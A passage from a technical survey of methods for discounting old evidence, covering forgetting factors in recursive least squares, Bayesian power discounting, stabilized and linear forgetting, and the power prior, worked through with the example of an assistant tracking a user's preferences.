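| 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 10.5 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| 52 | 10.5 | 1.6 | 0.06 |
| 104 | 10.5 | 0.88 | 0.0003 |

Calendar forgetting raises the variance by about 10.5% a week. While ratings keep the variance at 0.095, this increase is 0.01, which equals q², so exponential decay suits a steady stream of data. During a silence the increases compound. By week 45 the agent is less certain than if it considered every level from 0 to 10 equally likely, a point the random walk takes almost 16 years to reach. By week 52 the variance is about 17 and grows by 1.8 a week, or 180 times q².

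Exponential decay can also be too slow at first if the agent starts with more precision than a steady stream of ratings would support. The formality estimate started with a precision of 50. With λ = 0.9, its precision stays higher through week 24 than it would under the random walk, and is lower after that.

Suppose θ follows the random walk and one rating arrives after 52 weeks of silence. By then the old estimate has an expected squared error of 0.62. The Kalman filter gives the new rating a weight of 38%, which reduces the error to 0.38. Calendar forgetting gives it a weight of 95%, which raises the error to 0.90, so the agent would have done better to ignore the rating. Per-observation forgetting gives it a weight of only 10%, which reduces the error to 0.51, but the agent reports a variance of 0.095, less than a fifth of that error.

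If the agent has the dates and an estimate of q, it can add nq² to the variance after a gap of n weeks. After a year without evidence, this is equivalent to a single forgetting factor of 0.15, whereas 52 weekly discounts multiply to 0.006. With many parameters, the agent needs a drift rate for each one and an estimate of how they move together, while exponential forgetting needs only λ. The random walk can also understate the uncertainty. If the user took a new job during that year and now wants three points more detail, the change is nearly four times the standard deviation that the random walk predicts.

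### Letting forecast errors set the forgetting factor

One way to limit windup is to forget only when forecasts get worse. Fortescue, Kershenbaum and Ydstie, whose 1979 report was an early example of a variable λ, published their method in a journal in 1981. The difficulty is deciding when errors have grown by more than chance would explain. In 2022, Mohseni and Bernstein, in *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Rate Forgetting Based on the F-Test*, used a standard test for comparing two variances. Their rule calculates

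g = (standard deviation of recent forecast errors) / (standard deviation over a longer period) − c

where c is the square root of the test's critical value. If g is positive, λ = 1/(1 + ηg), where η sets the strength of the response. Otherwise λ = 1 and nothing is forgotten.

Their simulations compared the last 11 errors with the last 81, using η = 1 and a significance level of 0.001. With these settings, forgetting begins when the standard deviation of the recent errors is about 1.84 times that of the longer series, and a ratio of 2.34 gives λ = 0.67. The simulated system was a weight on a spring whose stiffness and damping changed abruptly at step 100. Without noise, the estimates converged to the new values within 20 steps in all 1,000 runs. With a constant λ of 0.99, they still hadn't converged by the end of the simulation at step 200. With noise, most runs of the new method converged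 within 50 steps.

The strict threshold made a large difference. An earlier version of the rule began forgetting whenever the ratio exceeded 1, roughly a significance level of 0.5. At step 80, before anything had changed, it was discarding data in 26% of runs.

In another set of simulations, Mohseni and Bernstein switched off the input at step 100. The variance stayed bounded in all 1,000 runs of the F-test method but kept growing under the constant λ.

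The method is harder to apply to a user's weekly ratings, because with these settings it would need more than a year and a half of them before it could start to forget. The test is also sensitive to errors that don't follow a bell curve, which are likely with careless ratings. It can miss slow drift, because slow drift raises both standard deviations together.

The method also uses a single λ for all of θ. If a change in detail lowers λ to 0.67 for five weeks, precision about formality falls from 50 to 6.6, although nothing suggests that formality has changed. During a silence there are no forecast errors, so λ stays at 1 and the agent remains as confident as under per-observation discounting.

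### Forgetting only in the directions of new evidence

If the agent knows in advance which parts of θ change fastest, it can give each part its own forgetting factor. Lai and Bernstein's survey includes such a rule for two parameters. With a factor of 0.99 for formality, a precision of 50 falls to about 30 after a year instead of to 0.2, so separate factors slow windup but don't prevent it.

Directional forgetting discounts only the directions of θ on which new evidence bears. Shin and Lee (2020), in *A New Exponential Forgetting Algorithm for Recursive Least-Squares Parameter Estimation*, trace it to a 1984 paper by Rudolf Kulhavý and Miroslav Kárný. In the notation used for recursive least squares, the 1984 rule is

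Rₜ = Rₜ₋₁ + βₜφₜφₜᵀ

βₜ = λ − (1−λ)/(φₜᵀRₜ₋₁⁻¹φₜ)

The coefficient β combines the gain from the new rating with the discount on old evidence in the same direction, and it is negative when the discount exceeds the gain. When an agent with precision r about detail receives a rating of detail, r becomes λ(r+1). At λ = 0.9, repeated ratings bring r to 9 instead of 10, because the rule also discounts the new rating. Precision about formality stays at 50.

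This rule prevents windup in the two-part example, but it has a different weakness when ratings mix several parts of θ. Shin and Lee report that the precision matrix has no guaranteed upper limit, even when the inputs are persistently exciting. The agent may become so certain in some directions that it stops responding to new ratings, which is the problem forgetting was meant to solve.

Cao and Schwartz removed this weakness in 2000 by splitting R into a part that the new rating bears on and a remainder. Their rule is

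Rₜ = Rₜ₋₁ − (1−λ)(Rₜ₋₁φₜφₜᵀRₜ₋₁)/(φₜᵀRₜ₋₁φₜ) + φₜφₜᵀ

In the earlier example of work and leisure replies, R had rows (10, 5) and (5, 5), and a rating of a work reply had φ = (1, 1). The part of R that this rating bears on has rows (9, 6) and (6, 4), which leaves a remainder with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The rule multiplies only the first part by 0.9 and then adds the new evidence, so the updated R has rows (10.1, 5.4) and (5.4, 5.6).

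If the next fifty ratings all concern work, exponential forgetting reduces the precision about leisure replies from 5 to 0.03, while the directional rule reduces it only to about 4.1. The directional rule still reduces it slightly because a change in the user's taste for work replies could partly be a change in the base level that work and leisure replies share.

Lai and Bernstein (2024), in *SIFt-RLS*, extend this rule to several observations at once and derive explicit limits on the precision. Their method ignores any input whose squared size is below a threshold ε, because an almost empty rating could otherwise trigger a full discount while adding hardly any evidence. This filter keeps precision at or above the smaller of ε/(1−λ) and its lowest initial value, even when the inputs are not persistently exciting. At λ = 0.9, a threshold of 0.01 gives a floor of 0.1. A higher threshold raises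 the floor but discards more weak evidence.

Goel and colleagues' variable-direction forgetting has the same aim. It uses the singular value decomposition of R, which splits the matrix into perpendicular directions, to find the directions in which new evidence is arriving. The update is Rₜ = ΛRₜ₋₁Λ + φₜφₜᵀ, where the matrix Λ shrinks Rₜ₋₁ only in those directions.

Directional forgetting is in effect per-observation discounting with a separate count for each direction, and it fails in the same way when no evidence arrives. After two years without a formality rating, the agent still assigns its formality estimate a precision of 50, or a standard error of 0.14. If formality has drifted at q = 0.1, the true standard error is just over 1. The estimate no longer swings wildly when a rating arrives, but now it hardly moves.

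Directional methods can also be slow to react when evidence is plentiful. Shin and Lee simulated the rolling motion of an aircraft whose aerodynamic parameters changed abruptly after 50 seconds. Ten seconds later they added noise, with little other variation to learn from. Exponential forgetting adapted quickly to the change but then diverged under the noise. The two directional methods stayed bounded but had not recovered from the change when the noise began. This was one simulated system, which Shin and Lee used to argue for their own method.

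### Storing evidence in a second layer

*Discrete-time Two-Layered Forgetting RLS Identification under Finite Excitation* (Tsuruhara and Ito, 2025) combines directional and exponential forgetting. An inner layer stores a matrix Ω summarizing past inputs and a vector M summarizing the matching observations. Each rating adds φφᵀ/(1+φᵀφ) to Ω and φy/(1+φᵀφ) to M, and directional forgetting keeps both from growing without limit.

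The outer layer then fits θ so that Ωθ is close to M, using ordinary exponential forgetting. Its precision follows the rule

Rₜ = λRₜ₋₁ + Ωₜ²

Because Ω retains directions that the user rated long ago, the outer layer receives information in every direction at every step. The method therefore needs only finite rather than persistent excitation, so the inputs must cover every direction only during some limited period. In a simulation with four parameters, Ω covered every direction after four steps, although the input was a single sine wave that was not persistently exciting. The outer λ could then be as low as 0.01 without causing windup.

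Tsuruhara and Ito argue that directional forgetting alone doesn't converge to the true parameters, even with persistent excitation. For Cao and Schwartz's rule, this claim conflicts with a theorem in *SIFt-RLS*, where Lai and Bernstein prove exponential convergence for fixed, noise-free parameters when the inputs that pass the filter are persistently exciting.

The convergence proof for the two-layered method also assumes constant θ and no noise. With noisy ratings, the method counts the same evidence repeatedly. Suppose the user rates formality once and then rates only detail. The formality rating adds 0.5 to Ω, so it adds 0.25 to the outer precision at every later step. At λ = 0.9 that precision settles at 2.5, although a single rating has a precision of only 1. The agent avoids windup by becoming more confident about formality each week without new evidence about it.

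### Resetting to a chosen precision

In *Exponential Resetting*, Lai and Bernstein start by rewriting exponential forgetting. Multiplying R by λ is the same as subtracting (1−λ)(R − 0), so forgetting pulls the precision towards zero. They replace the zero with a positive-definite matrix R∞ that the designer chooses:

Rₜ = λRₜ₋₁ + (1−λ)R∞ + φₜφₜᵀ

Without new evidence, the precision matrix R converges to R∞. In their simulation, exponential resetting kept the largest variance at or below 1 when inputs were weak, and performed almost as well as exponential forgetting while inputs were informative. Shin and Lee's own method adds a fixed amount δ to each diagonal entry of R at every step, so it is the special case in which every direction has the same floor.

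If the agent keeps its precision for formality from falling below the original prior precision of 0.25, a rating with φ = (1, 0.1) that is one point too high moves the formality estimate by at most about 0.35 points. After 81 weeks of ordinary forgetting, the same rating would move it by nearly five points.

With a floor this low, precision still falls too fast for a user whose preferences drift slowly. Starting from the steady state of the weekly example, it falls to 0.31 after a year without evidence, while under the random walk it would be 1.6. If the designer raises the floor to R∞ = 1.6, precision stays within about 20% of the random walk's value throughout the first year.

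While ratings arrive every week, the agent is only slightly overconfident: it computes a variance of 0.083 when its expected squared error is 0.096. After two years without ratings, the floor is too high, because the random walk's precision has fallen to 0.88 while the agent's remains at 1.6. The best R∞ therefore depends on how long the gaps between ratings usually last.

Exponential resetting also takes more computation. With n parameters and one rating at a time, ordinary recursive least squares needs a number of operations proportional to n². Adding R∞ rules out the usual shortcut for updating the inverse of R, so the number of operations becomes proportional to n³. Lai and Bernstein's cyclic resetting needs less computation because it restores only one direction of R∞ at each step, covering all n directions in n steps.

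When no evidence arrives, precision under cyclic resetting varies around R∞ by a factor of up to 1/λ^(n−1), where n is the number of parameters. At λ = 0.9, this factor is only 1.4 for four parameters but about 175 for fifty, so cyclic resetting needs a λ close to 1 when n is large. At λ = 0.99, the factor for fifty parameters is 1.6.

The *bayesianbandits* documentation recommends directional forgetting when there are many features and some rarely appear in the data, and notes that users can combine it with a floor like the one in exponential resetting. In the two-part example, directional forgetting would make ratings of detail erase what the agent knows about formality more slowly. The floor would still matter if the agent also discounted what it knows about formality based on elapsed time.

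Resetting changes only the agent's precision, not its estimate. After a long silence, the agent still expects the user to want a formality of 3, but with less confidence. Stabilized forgetting updates the precision in the same way and can also move the estimate towards a fallback value.

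## Bayesian discounting and stabilized forgetting, 1979 to 1993

Recursive least squares works with numerical ratings and describes the agent's uncertainty with a precision matrix, but much of the evidence about preferences takes other forms, such as which proposals a user accepted. In the late 1970s, Bayesian statisticians found a way to discount a belief expressed as any probability distribution, and in 1993 two control engineers combined this method with a fallback belief.

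### Raising a belief to a power

Smith (1977), in *Problems in Bayesian Statistics Relating to Discontinuous Phenomena, Catastrophe Theory, and Forecasting*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Warwick, extended Bayesian forecasting to models without bell curves. One result was the power steady model, which reached a journal in 1979. Between one observation and the next, the forecaster raises the posterior density to a power λ between 0 and 1 and rescales it so that the probabilities again add up to 1:

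next prior ∝ (posterior)^λ

The new belief peaks in the same place as the old one but is flatter. A bell curve with precision R has a density proportional to e^(−R(θ−m)²/2), so raising it to the power λ multiplies R by λ and doesn't change the centre m. For bell curves, this is exponential forgetting. In the 1979 paper, Smith also gave versions for yes-or-no answers, counts, and measurements in which extreme errors are fairly common.

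*Dynamic generalized linear models for non-Gaussian time series forecasting* (Triantafyllopoulos, 2008) summarizes a reason for flattening a belief by raising its density to a power. Suppose an estimate counts as right if it falls within a fixed distance of the truth. If the belief has a single peak, the best estimate is the point with equal densities at that distance on either side. Equal densities stay equal when raised to the same power, so between observations the best estimate stays the same while its chance of being wrong rises.

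To see the rule at work on yes-or-no answers, suppose an assistant proposes one task a week and the user accepts it with an unknown probability p. The usual belief about p is a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to p^(a−1)(1−p)^(b−1) and whose mean is a/(a+b). Beta(1, 1) is uniform, with every value of p equally likely. Each acceptance adds 1 to a and each refusal adds 1 to b. Raising the density to the power λ gives

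Beta(λa + 1 − λ, λb + 1 − λ)

Triantafyllopoulos prints the constant in this update's formula for a + b as 2 − λ, but it should be 2 − 2λ. If an agent used the printed version with λ = 0.9, its estimate of the share of proposals the user accepts would drift towards about 9% whenever it received no new evidence.

A more basic problem with the power steady model is that its result depends on the scale used to describe the belief, and the rule doesn't specify which scale to use. An agent could equally well describe its belief in terms of the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)). On that scale the same belief has a density proportional to p^a(1−p)^b, and raising it to the power λ gives Beta(λa, λb). This keeps the mean of p fixed, whereas applying the rule on the original scale keeps the peak fixed.

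The model is also limited because it ties a forecast's spread to its location, as Grunwald, Hamza and Hyndman (1997) pointed out in *Some Properties and Generalizations of Non‐negative Bayesian Time Series Models*. Suppose the agent forecasts how many proposals a user will accept each week, using the standard (Poisson) model for counts. After a long record, the variance of the forecast settles at its mean divided by λ. At λ = 0.9, a forecast of 9 acceptances has a variance of 10, even if the user's weekly counts vary much more.

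### A discount factor in place of a drift variance

Jamal Ameen, Jeff Harrison and Mike West brought discounting into the dynamic linear model, the forecasters' version of the Kalman filter. In the ordinary dynamic linear model, the forecaster must supply a covariance matrix for the drift. Ameen (1984), in *Discount Bayesian models and forecasting*, objected that this leads to ambiguity and to problems with the scale of the predictors.

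Suppose an agent predicts ratings from the length of each reply. If it switches from measuring length in hundreds of words to single words, the coefficient on length becomes 100 times smaller, and the variance of its drift must become 10,000 times smaller. If the agent kept the old variance, it would treat a stable preference as very unstable. A discount factor of 0.9 means the same thing in either unit, because it specifies the drift as a percentage of the current uncertainty.

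In *Power Weighted Densities for Time Series Data*, McCarthy and Jensen (2014) show that West and Harrison's discounting gives the same belief as weighting each observation's likelihood by a power of the discount factor when the data are a single level observed with bell-curve errors. The estimate is the exponentially weighted average from the weekly example, and its variance is σ² divided by the total weight. McCarthy and Jensen note that the equivalence doesn't hold for other kinds of data.

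Ameen also proposed a more general class of models for sudden changes and for "management by exception", in which a routine forecast runs until someone intervenes with new information. An assistant could similarly use λ = 0.95 in ordinary weeks and λ = 0.2 in the week when the user mentions a new job. This would cut the precision by 80% that week without making the assistant forget quickly for the rest of the year.

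### Kulhavý and Zarrop's fallback

None of these methods specifies what the agent should believe once the evidence is gone, so they all allow windup. In 1993 Rudolf Kulhavý, who had helped develop directional forgetting, and Martin Zarrop addressed this by treating forgetting as a choice between two beliefs. *Approximate Bayesian Filtering Using Stabilized Forgetting* (Azizi and Quinn, 2015) sets out the argument.

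The agent knows that θ may have changed since the last observation, but it has no law of change from which to calculate the new belief. It does have its posterior f, which would be right if nothing had changed. It also has an alternative distribution h, which describes what it would believe if the posterior no longer applied. The new belief g should be close to both. Using the Kullback-Leibler divergence D to measure closeness, the agent chooses the g that minimizes

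λ D(g‖f) + (1−λ) D(g‖h)

Both divergences average a log ratio under g, so they combine into a single average:

average of [ln g − λ ln f − (1−λ) ln h]

Now let Z be the total area under f^λ h^(1−λ), and let g* be that product divided by Z, so that it is a proper probability distribution. The expression becomes

D(g‖g*) − ln Z

The term ln Z doesn't depend on g, and the divergence is zero when g equals g* and positive otherwise. So the best choice is

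g* ∝ f^λ h^(1−λ)

This is a weighted geometric mean of the two beliefs. If h is uniform, it is a constant and drops out, which leaves Smith's rule. A forecaster who raises a density to a power is therefore falling back on a belief that is uniform on the scale the density uses. Specifying h explicitly removes this dependence on scale, because a change of scale multiplies f and h by the same factor and, since the powers λ and 1−λ add up to 1, multiplies g* by that factor too.

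For bell curves, with precision R and centre m for the posterior and R_h and m_h for the alternative, the update is

R′ = λR + (1−λ)R_h

m′ = [λRm + (1−λ)R_h m_h] / R′

Suppose the agent believes that the user wants a detail level of 7, with a precision of 10, and uses the initial prior from the weekly example, centred at 5 with precision 0.25, as the alternative. After one week without new evidence at λ = 0.9, the precision is 9.0 and the estimate is 6.99. After 20 weeks the precision is 1.4 and the estimate is 6.7, and after a year they are 0.29 and 5.3. The alternative's exponent passes one half after seven weeks, but the estimate takes about 35 weeks to move halfway to 5 because the alternative has such low precision.

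Like exponential resetting, the "stabilized" option in the bayesianbandits library updates only the precision. This amounts to using an alternative distribution centred on the current estimate.

Azizi and Quinn show that the same averaging works for the whole exponential family, a class of distributions that includes the Poisson and the bell curve. A count of observations and a running total calculated from them summarize a belief in this class. Forgetting averages both with the corresponding quantities of the alternative. The alternative acts like a stock of imaginary observations, and each silent week at λ = 0.9 replaces a tenth of the current evidence with a tenth of that stock. *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family* (2025) derives related discounted updates that need no iteration, including one for the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta to several options.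 The Dirichlet update would suit a user who chooses among seven kinds of reply instead of saying yes or no.

### Forty-five acceptances and a long silence

Suppose the agent starts with a uniform belief about p and the user accepts 45 of its first 50 proposals. The posterior is Beta(46, 6), with a mean of 0.88. The agent then receives no more responses and applies λ = 0.9 every week. Plain forgetting multiplies both parameters by 0.9. Stabilized forgetting, with the uniform initial prior as the alternative, also adds 0.1 to each.

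| Silent weeks | Plain forgetting | Mean | Stabilized forgetting | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Beta(46, 6) | 0.88 | Beta(46, 6) | 0.88 |
| 10 | Beta(16.0, 2.1) | 0.88 | Beta(16.7, 2.7) | 0.86 |
| 20 | Beta(5.6, 0.73) | 0.88 | Beta(6.5, 1.6) | 0.80 |
| 52 | Beta(0.19, 0.025) | 0.88 | Beta(1.2, 1.02) | 0.54 |

Under plain forgetting, the second parameter has fallen below 1 by week 20, so the density rises without limit as p approaches 1. Just after the fiftieth proposal, the agent put the probability that the user accepts more than 99% of proposals at about 1 in 80,000. After 20 weeks in which it learned nothing, it puts that probability at 13%. Under stabilized forgetting, the probability is 0.9%.

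If the silence continues, plain forgetting moves the belief toward the two ends of the scale rather than toward ignorance, with a probability of 88% that the user accepts everything and 12% that the user accepts nothing. A single answer can then overturn this belief. If the user refuses a proposal after a year, the mean falls from 0.88 to 0.16 under plain forgetting, but only from 0.54 to 0.37 under stabilized forgetting.

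Under stabilized forgetting, the precision about p falls from 519 to 57 after 20 weeks and settles at 12, the precision of the uniform distribution. This endpoint is safe, but if the user hasn't changed, the agent's estimate grows more biased, since no recorded evidence supports a mean of 0.54.

Triantafyllopoulos avoids the compounding by applying the power only once, however far ahead the forecast is. The belief for 20 weeks from now is then the same as the belief for next week, Beta(41.5, 5.5). This prevents windup, but it also assumes that the person's preference is no more likely to change over 20 weeks than over one.

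### Averaging the beliefs instead

Kulhavý and Zarrop's criterion puts the new belief first in each divergence. If the agent puts it second, it minimizes

λ D(f‖g) + (1−λ) D(h‖g)

The only part that depends on g is the average of −ln g under the mixture λf + (1−λ)h. Such an average is smallest when g equals the belief that supplies the weights, so the solution is

g = λf + (1−λ)h

This weighted arithmetic mean is called linear forgetting. Kulhavý and František Kraus compared the two rules in *On duality of regularized exponential and linear forgetting* (1996).

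Linear forgetting is exactly what Bayes' rule gives if θ stays the same with probability λ each week and otherwise jumps to a new value drawn from h. At λ = 0.9, the user would change their mind completely every ten weeks on average. In the acceptance example, the probability that no jump has occurred after 20 silent weeks is 12%, so the mean is 0.55, compared with 0.80 under the geometric mean.

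The rules also respond differently to surprises. Suppose the user whose preferred detail is 7 with precision 10 next gives a rating of 4. With the geometric mean, the estimate moves to 6.7. With linear forgetting, the agent compares two explanations, an unlucky rating and a jump. It puts the probability of a jump at 74% and lowers its estimate to 4.9. If it had assumed one jump a year (λ = 0.98), it would have put the probability at 34% and moved to 5.9. Such a large move is appropriate if the user has started a new job, but not if the rating was careless. The calculation also depends on the assumption that ratings three points off are very rare.

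Kárný and Andrýsek (2009), in *Use of Kullback–Leibler divergence for forgetting*, argue that stabilized forgetting puts the arguments of the divergence in the wrong order. They rely on a 1979 result by José Bernardo, which implies that when one probability distribution approximates another, the one being approximated should come first. D(f‖g) is the expected loss, on a logarithmic scoring rule, from reporting g when f is right. If f is right with probability λ and h is right otherwise, the expected loss from reporting g is the sum that leads to linear forgetting.

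Kárný and Andrýsek attribute the popularity of the reversed order to convenience. The geometric mean of two bell curves is another bell curve, and the same holds for beta distributions, so the agent only has to update the same few parameters. A mixture of two bell curves isn't a bell curve, and under linear forgetting each new rating adds another component to the mixture. They therefore keep the proper order but restrict g to the convenient family.

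For bell curves, this means using the curve with the same mean and variance as the mixture. In the detail example, that curve has a mean of 6.8 and a variance of 0.85. A rating of 4 would move the mean to 5.5, between the results of the other two rules. Kárný and Andrýsek report better parameter tracking with their method. But the alternative in this example is so vague that the precision falls from 10 to 1.2 in one week, so the method would need a more informative alternative or a λ much closer to 1.

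The argument about scoring holds if one of the two beliefs is right, as when a user either still has the old preference or has a new one unrelated to it. If the preference has drifted by a tenth of a point, neither belief is quite right, and the logarithmic score is no longer a reason to prefer the mixture.

Since λ is a probability in linear forgetting, an agent can give it a prior and learn it from the record. *The Hierarchical Adaptive Forgetting Variational Filter* (2018) describes a 2017 method that does this. It also introduces its own method for the geometric mean, in which the agent learns λ and θ together. The agent's estimate of λ then depends partly on its prior for λ and on how uncertain it already is about θ.

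### What to fall back on

The next table keeps the 45 acceptances and λ = 0.9 but changes the alternative distribution. The population average uses an assumed 60% acceptance rate among other users and has the same weight as ten answers. The confirmed profile uses a rate of about nine proposals in ten, which the user is assumed to have confirmed after once reviewing a summary of their preferences.

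| Alternative | Belief after 20 silent weeks | Mean | Mean after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial prior, Beta(1, 1) | Beta(6.5, 1.6) | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Population average, Beta(6, 4) | Beta(10.9, 4.2) | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Last confirmed profile, Beta(9, 1) | Beta(13.5, 1.6) | 0.89 | 0.90 |

An agent that uses the initial prior assumes the least, but a uniform prior has a mean of 0.5, which pulls down the estimate for a user who accepts nearly everything. A population average is a better guess about someone whose old preference has gone. It works worst for unusual users, who may benefit most from an assistant that learns, because the agent's estimate of their tastes moves toward the average whenever they provide no new evidence.

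Using the confirmed profile as the alternative distribution keeps what is particular to the user. But the profile is also old evidence, and stabilized forgetting never discounts the alternative. If the user confirmed the profile three years ago, the agent will return to a three-year-old preference after every period without new evidence, with the same confidence each time. The profile's distribution would need to widen with age, or the agent could ask the user to confirm the profile again.

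An alternative with high precision also biases the estimate while ratings are still arriving. With weekly ratings and σ = 1, the estimate's precision settles at R_h + 1/(1−λ), and the alternative's share of the estimate is R_h divided by that total. At λ = 0.9, an alternative with precision 0.25 has a share of 2.4%, so if its centre is two points from the truth, the lasting bias is 0.05 points. With precision 5, the share is one third and the bias is 0.67 points.

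In return, the confident alternative reduces the estimation noise. If θ is constant and λ = 0.9, an alternative with precision 5 cuts the noise variance from 0.053 to 0.023. The expected squared error falls only if the alternative is within about half a point of the truth. An agent that can't choose its alternative that accurately should give it a low precision.

### Forgetting as a substitute for a model of change

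A Bayesian can object that a separate rule for discounting old evidence should be unnecessary. Old evidence is as true as it was, but it is about an earlier θ. If the agent has a model of how θ changes, Bayes' rule determines how informative that evidence is about the current θ.

Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2026) make a version of this argument in *Forgetting is Everywhere*. They define forgetting as a change in an agent's predictions that no new information justifies, and they prove that exact Bayesian updating never produces one. An agent that discounts at λ = 0.9 but treats θ as fixed when forecasting would today forecast a rating 20 weeks from now with a variance of 1.1. If it receives no evidence in those 20 weeks, its forecast for the same rating will then have a variance of 1.8. A Kalman filter's variance for θ also grows without new evidence, but its forecasts include that growth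 from the start, so its forecast for that date stays the same.

The right model can also make the estimates much more accurate. Suppose that θ drifts by about 0.1 points a week but is pulled very gently towards 5, so that its long-run variance is 4, the same as the initial prior's. For the user whose preferred detail was 7, the exact calculation after a year without ratings gives an estimate of 6.9 and a variance of 0.58. Stabilized forgetting at λ = 0.9 gives an estimate of 5.3 and a variance of 3.4. Most of the difference comes from using the same λ whether or not ratings arrive. With a factor of about 0.96 in the weeks without ratings, stabilized forgetting would give an estimate of 6.8 and the same variance as the exact calculation.

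The usual reply is that the agent seldom knows the right model. Besides the drift rates, it would have to specify how often each preference jumps and to what value. Most users give too few ratings for the agent to estimate any of this well.

McCarthy and Jensen offer some support from finance. They predicted monthly returns for 30 industry portfolios from 1926 to 2014, using three market factors whose influence changed over time. Down-weighting old months exponentially, without modeling how that influence changed, gave better predictions than dynamic state-space models or rolling windows. Share returns are much noisier than most preference data, though, and each portfolio had 1,062 months of history, far more than an assistant is likely to have about any one user.

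Azizi and Quinn compared stabilized forgetting with the exact answer in simulations of a drifting quantity. Across 1,000 runs, the Kalman filter, which had the correct model, tracked the quantity best. Stabilized forgetting with λ = 0.9 also did well, which Azizi and Quinn attribute to the quantity changing slowly. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their settings, in which the variance of each step equals the variance of the noise. With those settings, the earlier formula for plain forgetting implies that 0.7 is the best of the three factors they tried and that 0.9 has an expected squared error about seven times the Kalman filter's. The comparison is weak evidence that forgetting comes close to the exact method, because they show it only as a plot, without error figures.

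There is better evidence that limiting forgetting helps when the law of change is unknown. *Forgetting Approaches to Improve Forecasting* (Hill and Rodrigues, 2022) compared several forgetting rules on US inflation and share returns. For inflation one quarter ahead, rules that bounded uncertainty tended to have significantly smaller errors than exponential forgetting, and stabilized linear forgetting did particularly well. The advantage was smaller a year ahead. For share returns, it was statistically significant at four months but not at one. Rules that set the amount of forgetting from recent forecast errors did less well than rules that bounded uncertainty.

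Forgetting may also help an agent that has the right model but can't apply it exactly. For example, after a choice between two replies, the posterior under the Bradley-Terry model isn't a bell curve. A program that stores it as one makes a small error at every update, and these errors can accumulate. *The Hierarchical Adaptive Forgetting Variational Filter* cites a 2014 result by Kárný that stabilized forgetting is essential for reducing the resulting gap between the true posterior and its approximation. An agent that learns from such choices might therefore need some forgetting even if the user's preferences never change.

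## The power prior of 2000 and its equivalence with forgetting

While forecasters and control engineers discount a continuing stream of observations, medical statisticians more often have one finished study and one new study, and must decide how much the first should influence the analysis of the second. Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, give an example from animal testing. Suppose 4 of 50 animals exposed to a chemical develop a certain tumour, compared with none of 50 unexposed animals. On its own, the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.12). But if the tumour has almost never appeared in unexposed animals in many past studies, four cases are hard to attribute to chance.

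The past studies can also mislead the analyst if the breed or the diagnosis has since changed, just as a user's old ratings can mislead an assistant.

### An exponent on the old likelihood

Let D0 be the old data, with n0 observations, and let π0(θ) be the initial prior, the belief held before any evidence. Ibrahim and Chen's power prior is

π(θ | D0, a0) ∝ L(θ | D0)^a0 π0(θ)

where L is the likelihood and the discount exponent a0 lies between 0 and 1. At a0 = 0 the old data drop out and only the initial prior remains. At a0 = 1 the formula is Bayes' rule, so the posterior from the old study becomes the prior for the new one. The likelihood of the new data then enters at full weight.

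For ratings with bell-curve errors, the exponent multiplies the precision of the old evidence. The n0 old ratings contribute a0n0/σ² instead of n0/σ², as much as a0n0 fresh ratings would. This number is the borrowed sample size. Suppose an agent has 50 old ratings that average 4 and 10 new ones that average 7. With a flat initial prior, its estimate is

(10 × 7 + 50a0 × 4) / (10 + 50a0)

which is 7.0 at a0 = 0, 6.0 at a0 = 0.1 and 4.5 at a0 = 1.

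The same formula works for choices. In the earlier example, a user's choice of the fuller reply favoured θ = 7 over θ = 4 by a factor of 7.4. With an exponent of 0.5, an old choice like this favours θ = 7 by a factor of only 2.7, the square root of 7.4. For choices, the borrowed sample size is only approximate, but Ibrahim and Chen report that for a large old study the power prior in many regression models approaches a bell curve centred on the old estimate, with a0 times the old study's precision.

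The method is still in use. In *From priors to performance*, Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026) begin their review of borrowing methods with this formula and quote US Food and Drug Administration guidance that allows "down-weighting of earlier data relative to contemporaneous data". They also warn that indiscriminate borrowing can bias estimates and produce too many false positives.

### Several old data sets

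With several old studies, each likelihood gets its own exponent:

π(θ | D0₁, …, D0_H) ∝ L(θ | D0₁)^a0₁ × … × L(θ | D0_H)^a0_H × π0(θ)

Ibrahim and Chen applied this version to a test of a disinfectant on female mice. Liver tumours appeared in 13 of 50 unexposed mice, 15 of 44 at the lower dose and 17 of 44 at the higher one. They also had data from 70 earlier studies, in which 871 of 3,488 mice had liver tumours. The test for a dose effect gave p = 0.281 without the earlier studies, and p = 0.041 with every exponent set to 1 in a model that included only the dose.

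The tumour rate was 25% in the old studies, close to the 26% among the new unexposed mice, which makes the rates of 34% and 39% in the exposed groups look less like chance. But at full weight the old mice outnumber the new ones by about 25 to 1, and the old studies differed widely. One had a single mouse with a tumour and another had 54. With a separate exponent for each study, an analyst can give some studies more weight than others.

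The separate data sets about a user's preferences could be last month's choices, last year's ratings and a questionnaire from three years ago. The formula doesn't require the exponents to fall with age, so an agent could give the questionnaire a higher exponent than last year's ratings if the user had answered it more carefully.

### Two AIDS trials

Ibrahim and Chen's main example for a single old study combines two trials of the drug zidovudine (AZT) against a placebo. The old trial had 823 patients with complete data. The new one had 183, all with hereditary clotting disorders. In both, the outcome was whether a patient died or developed AIDS or AIDS-related complex, a milder stage of the disease. In 2000 they gave the exponent a0 a prior and learned its value. Chen and Ibrahim (2006), in *The Relationship Between the Power Prior and Hierarchical Models*, repeated the analysis with fixed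 exponents, which shows the effect of a0 more directly. The table gives the coefficient for treatment in a logistic regression that also includes age and CD4 (immune cell) count. A negative coefficient means fewer bad outcomes with the drug.

| a0 | Patients borrowed | Coefficient for treatment | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.057 | 0.380 | −0.80 to 0.70 |
| 0.415 | 342 | −0.344 | 0.196 | −0.72 to 0.04 |
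| 1 | 823 | −0.377 | 0.139 | −0.65 to −0.11 |

The standard deviations agree with the rule for precision. The new trial alone has a precision of 6.9, and full pooling raises it to 51.8, so the old trial contributes 44.8. Adding 41.5% of the old trial's contribution to 6.9 gives 25.5, compared with the 26.0 implied by the reported standard deviation.

Even at a0 = 0.415, the analysis borrows nearly twice as many patients as the new trial enrolled, and the estimate is close to its fully pooled value. The interval includes zero at 0.415 but not at 1. To judge whether the drug helps people with clotting disorders, a reader therefore has to decide how similar they are to the patients in the old trial. Ibrahim and Chen recommend repeating the analysis with both small and large weights on the old data rather than relying on a single weight.

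### Why repeated forgetting gives a power prior

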